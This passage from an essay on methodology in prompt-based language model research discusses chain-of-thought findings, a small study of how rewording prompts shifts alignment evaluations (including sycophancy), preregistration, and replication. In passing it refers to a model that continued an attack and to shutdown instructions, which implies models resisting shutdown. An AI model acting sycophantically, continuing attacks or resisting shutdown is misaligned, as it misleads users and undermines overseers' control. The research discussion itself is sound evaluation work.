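Holtzman and Tan give the example of a falsifiable claim that this phrase improves accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, but they don't specify a model or a date. By their account, Wei and colleagues first showed in 2022 that examples containing written reasoning raised models' mathematics scores, and Kojima and colleagues showed later that year that adding the phrase without any examples could also raise them.

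The phrase soon became less dependable. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) tested it with GPT-4, which sometimes wrote out steps, sometimes gave no reasoning, and sometimes gave its score before its reasons. When the prompt required reasons first, GPT-4 supplied them, but its performance was still 0.15 lower than without any request for reasoning. This was a test of social judgement, so it doesn't contradict the claim about mathematics, but it shows that the phrase doesn't help on every task.

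Meanwhile, developers began to train models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length before answering. Holtzman and Tan trace this training back to the original prompt. The training also changed what experiments with the phrase measure, because many newer models reason whether or not the prompt contains it. When Ariel and colleagues tested Qwen4-Max, the phrase helped little compared with asking for the answer alone, but the model did much worse when it had no room to reason.

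At least in that model, the phrase therefore no longer helped much, though written reasoning still did. The 2022 finding was probably true of models that reasoned only when something in the prompt led them to, but a researcher who tested only the phrase might conclude that the finding was false.

### Rephrased alignment evaluations

In 2026, a small team on a five-day training project tested whether rewording prompts changes the results of alignment evaluations. They used two existing tests, one of honesty and one of whether a model tries to persuade people of harmful or false claims. They also wrote a third for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The team used GPT-4o-mini to produce 26 variations of each prompt, from typing errors to changes of tone and framing, and ran them on 14 models.

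They expected more capable models to be less affected, and deeper changes to matter more than surface ones. The results supported neither hypothesis. Most effects differed between models and between tests. The clearest exception was that presenting a request as hypothetical consistently increased sycophancy. The increase was larger in less capable models, though a few weak Llama models accounted for much of that trend.

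The team called their data noisy and worried that they were cherry-picking this result. With 26 variations and three tests, about four of the 78 comparisons would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The experiment was also small, with only two or three original prompts per test and four answers per prompt for each variation. On a yes-or-no measure with two prompts, one changed answer moves the score by 12.5 points. Many scores were also close to zero or one before any rewording, which left little room for change in one direction.

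In the sycophancy test, rewording the prompt changed almost every model's score more than repeating the original did, which is modest evidence that wording matters in such tests. The study was too small to show whether the effects follow a pattern, so failing to find one shouldn't count against the inference account.

### What each remedy fixes

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Problem it leaves |
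|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | Changing the hypothesis, prompts or scoring after seeing the results | Unreported trial runs before registration |
| Held-out wordings | Keeping only the wordings that happened to work | The effect may be specific to one model |
| Reporting every prompt tried | Readers can't tell how many attempts failed | It depends on complete and honest records |
| Repetition on other models | Mistaking one model's quirk for a general pattern | The original result may still be wrong for the original model |
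| Archived model versions | Nobody can rerun the original experiment | The original prompts may have been selected |

Ordinary preregistration protects less in language model research than in psychology. A psychologist can't see participants' answers before recruiting them, but anyone can run a complete experiment on a released model and register the plan afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the prompts, the analysis and a rule for which models qualify, then using the first qualifying model released after registration. In the paper's data, the median wait would have been about ten days.

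Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations (combinations of prompt and settings) on up to 20 models in two tasks with known answers. In one, the models looked for AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, which people had presumably written. In the other, the models compared food diaries from two consecutive days, where the second day had fewer calories about half the time. They counted a configuration as a hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. On the next model released, 17 of 23 hacks failed in the first task and 32 of 44 in the second. In a test they had preregistered, six of seven failed.

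However, the threshold for a hack was low, at 53%. With 100 diary pairs, a conventional significance test would require 59%, which only two of the 44 hacks reached. About 24% of all usable results in the diary task passed the 53% threshold, and 27% of the hacked configurations passed it again on the next model. A configuration that had worked once was therefore barely more likely than any other to work again, which suggests that most of these hacks were luck. The protocol is good at stopping lucky results, but a prompt that biases every model in the same direction could still pass.

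Results from a later model can't explain why Claude Mythos 5 continued its attack. For questions like this about a particular model, held-out wordings work better than waiting for the next model. In the typing experiment, the experimenter could write 40 pairs of requests, set 20 aside at random, and revise the design freely using the rest. The experimenter would then run the 20 reserved pairs once and analyse them together. An analysis with a 5% false-positive rate keeps that rate however many versions the experimenter tried beforehand. But after any revision based on the reserved pairs, the experimenter needs new ones.

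Failed prompts are also worth reporting because they can help show the limits of an inference. Morris wants papers to describe whether successful prompts differed systematically from failed ones. For instance, if careless typing shortens answers about baking but not about tax, the failures suggest where the model stops inferring that the user is a beginner.

Researchers can easily archive an open model by saving its weights. With a hosted model, only the provider can keep the exact version available. Experimenters can still record the dated version name and settings and publish every answer, so that others can at least rescore the answers when the model is no longer available. Kosch and Feger want public research repositories to store registered prompts with precise model versions.

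### When a failed replication refutes a claim

Testing a claim about one model and one set of prompts requires rerunning those prompts on that model. If the effect is then absent from a large enough sample, either the original result was chance or the provider has changed the model. If the effect reappears in the rerun but disappears with new wordings, it holds for the original prompts, but a claim about careless typing in general was too broad.

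A failure to replicate on a different model refutes a claim only if the claim covers that model. The finding that GPT-4 has difficulty with rare ciphers still holds for GPT-4, although o1 later did about equally well on common and rare ones. But a failure on one model does count against a claim about language models in general, or an explanation that should apply widely. For example, if careless typing shortens answers because beginners on the web type that way, other models trained on similar text should show the same effect. If one of them doesn't, later training may have removed the effect, and testing its base model would help to check this. If the base model doesn't show the effect either, the explanation is doubtful.

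A failure to replicate in a second model doesn't always mean that the models differ. Suppose careless typing raises the share of simple answers by 10 percentage points in one model and 6 in another, each with a standard error of 4. Only the first effect is significant, but the effects differ by 4 points with a standard error of 5.7, so the results don't show that the models differ. If a model already gives simple answers to every baking question, the share can't rise, so the effect couldn't appear there.

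Holtzman and Tan reply to worries about generalisation by noting that several prompting methods, including step-by-step reasoning, have worked across model families "at large enough scales". DeepMind's clarified shutdown instructions, written for Gemini, also worked on o3 and o4-mini. But well-known methods are a biased sample, since methods that worked on only one model rarely became well known. The condition about scale is reasonable if the experimenter decides in advance which models are large enough, but an experimenter who adds it after a failure could use it to explain away any result.
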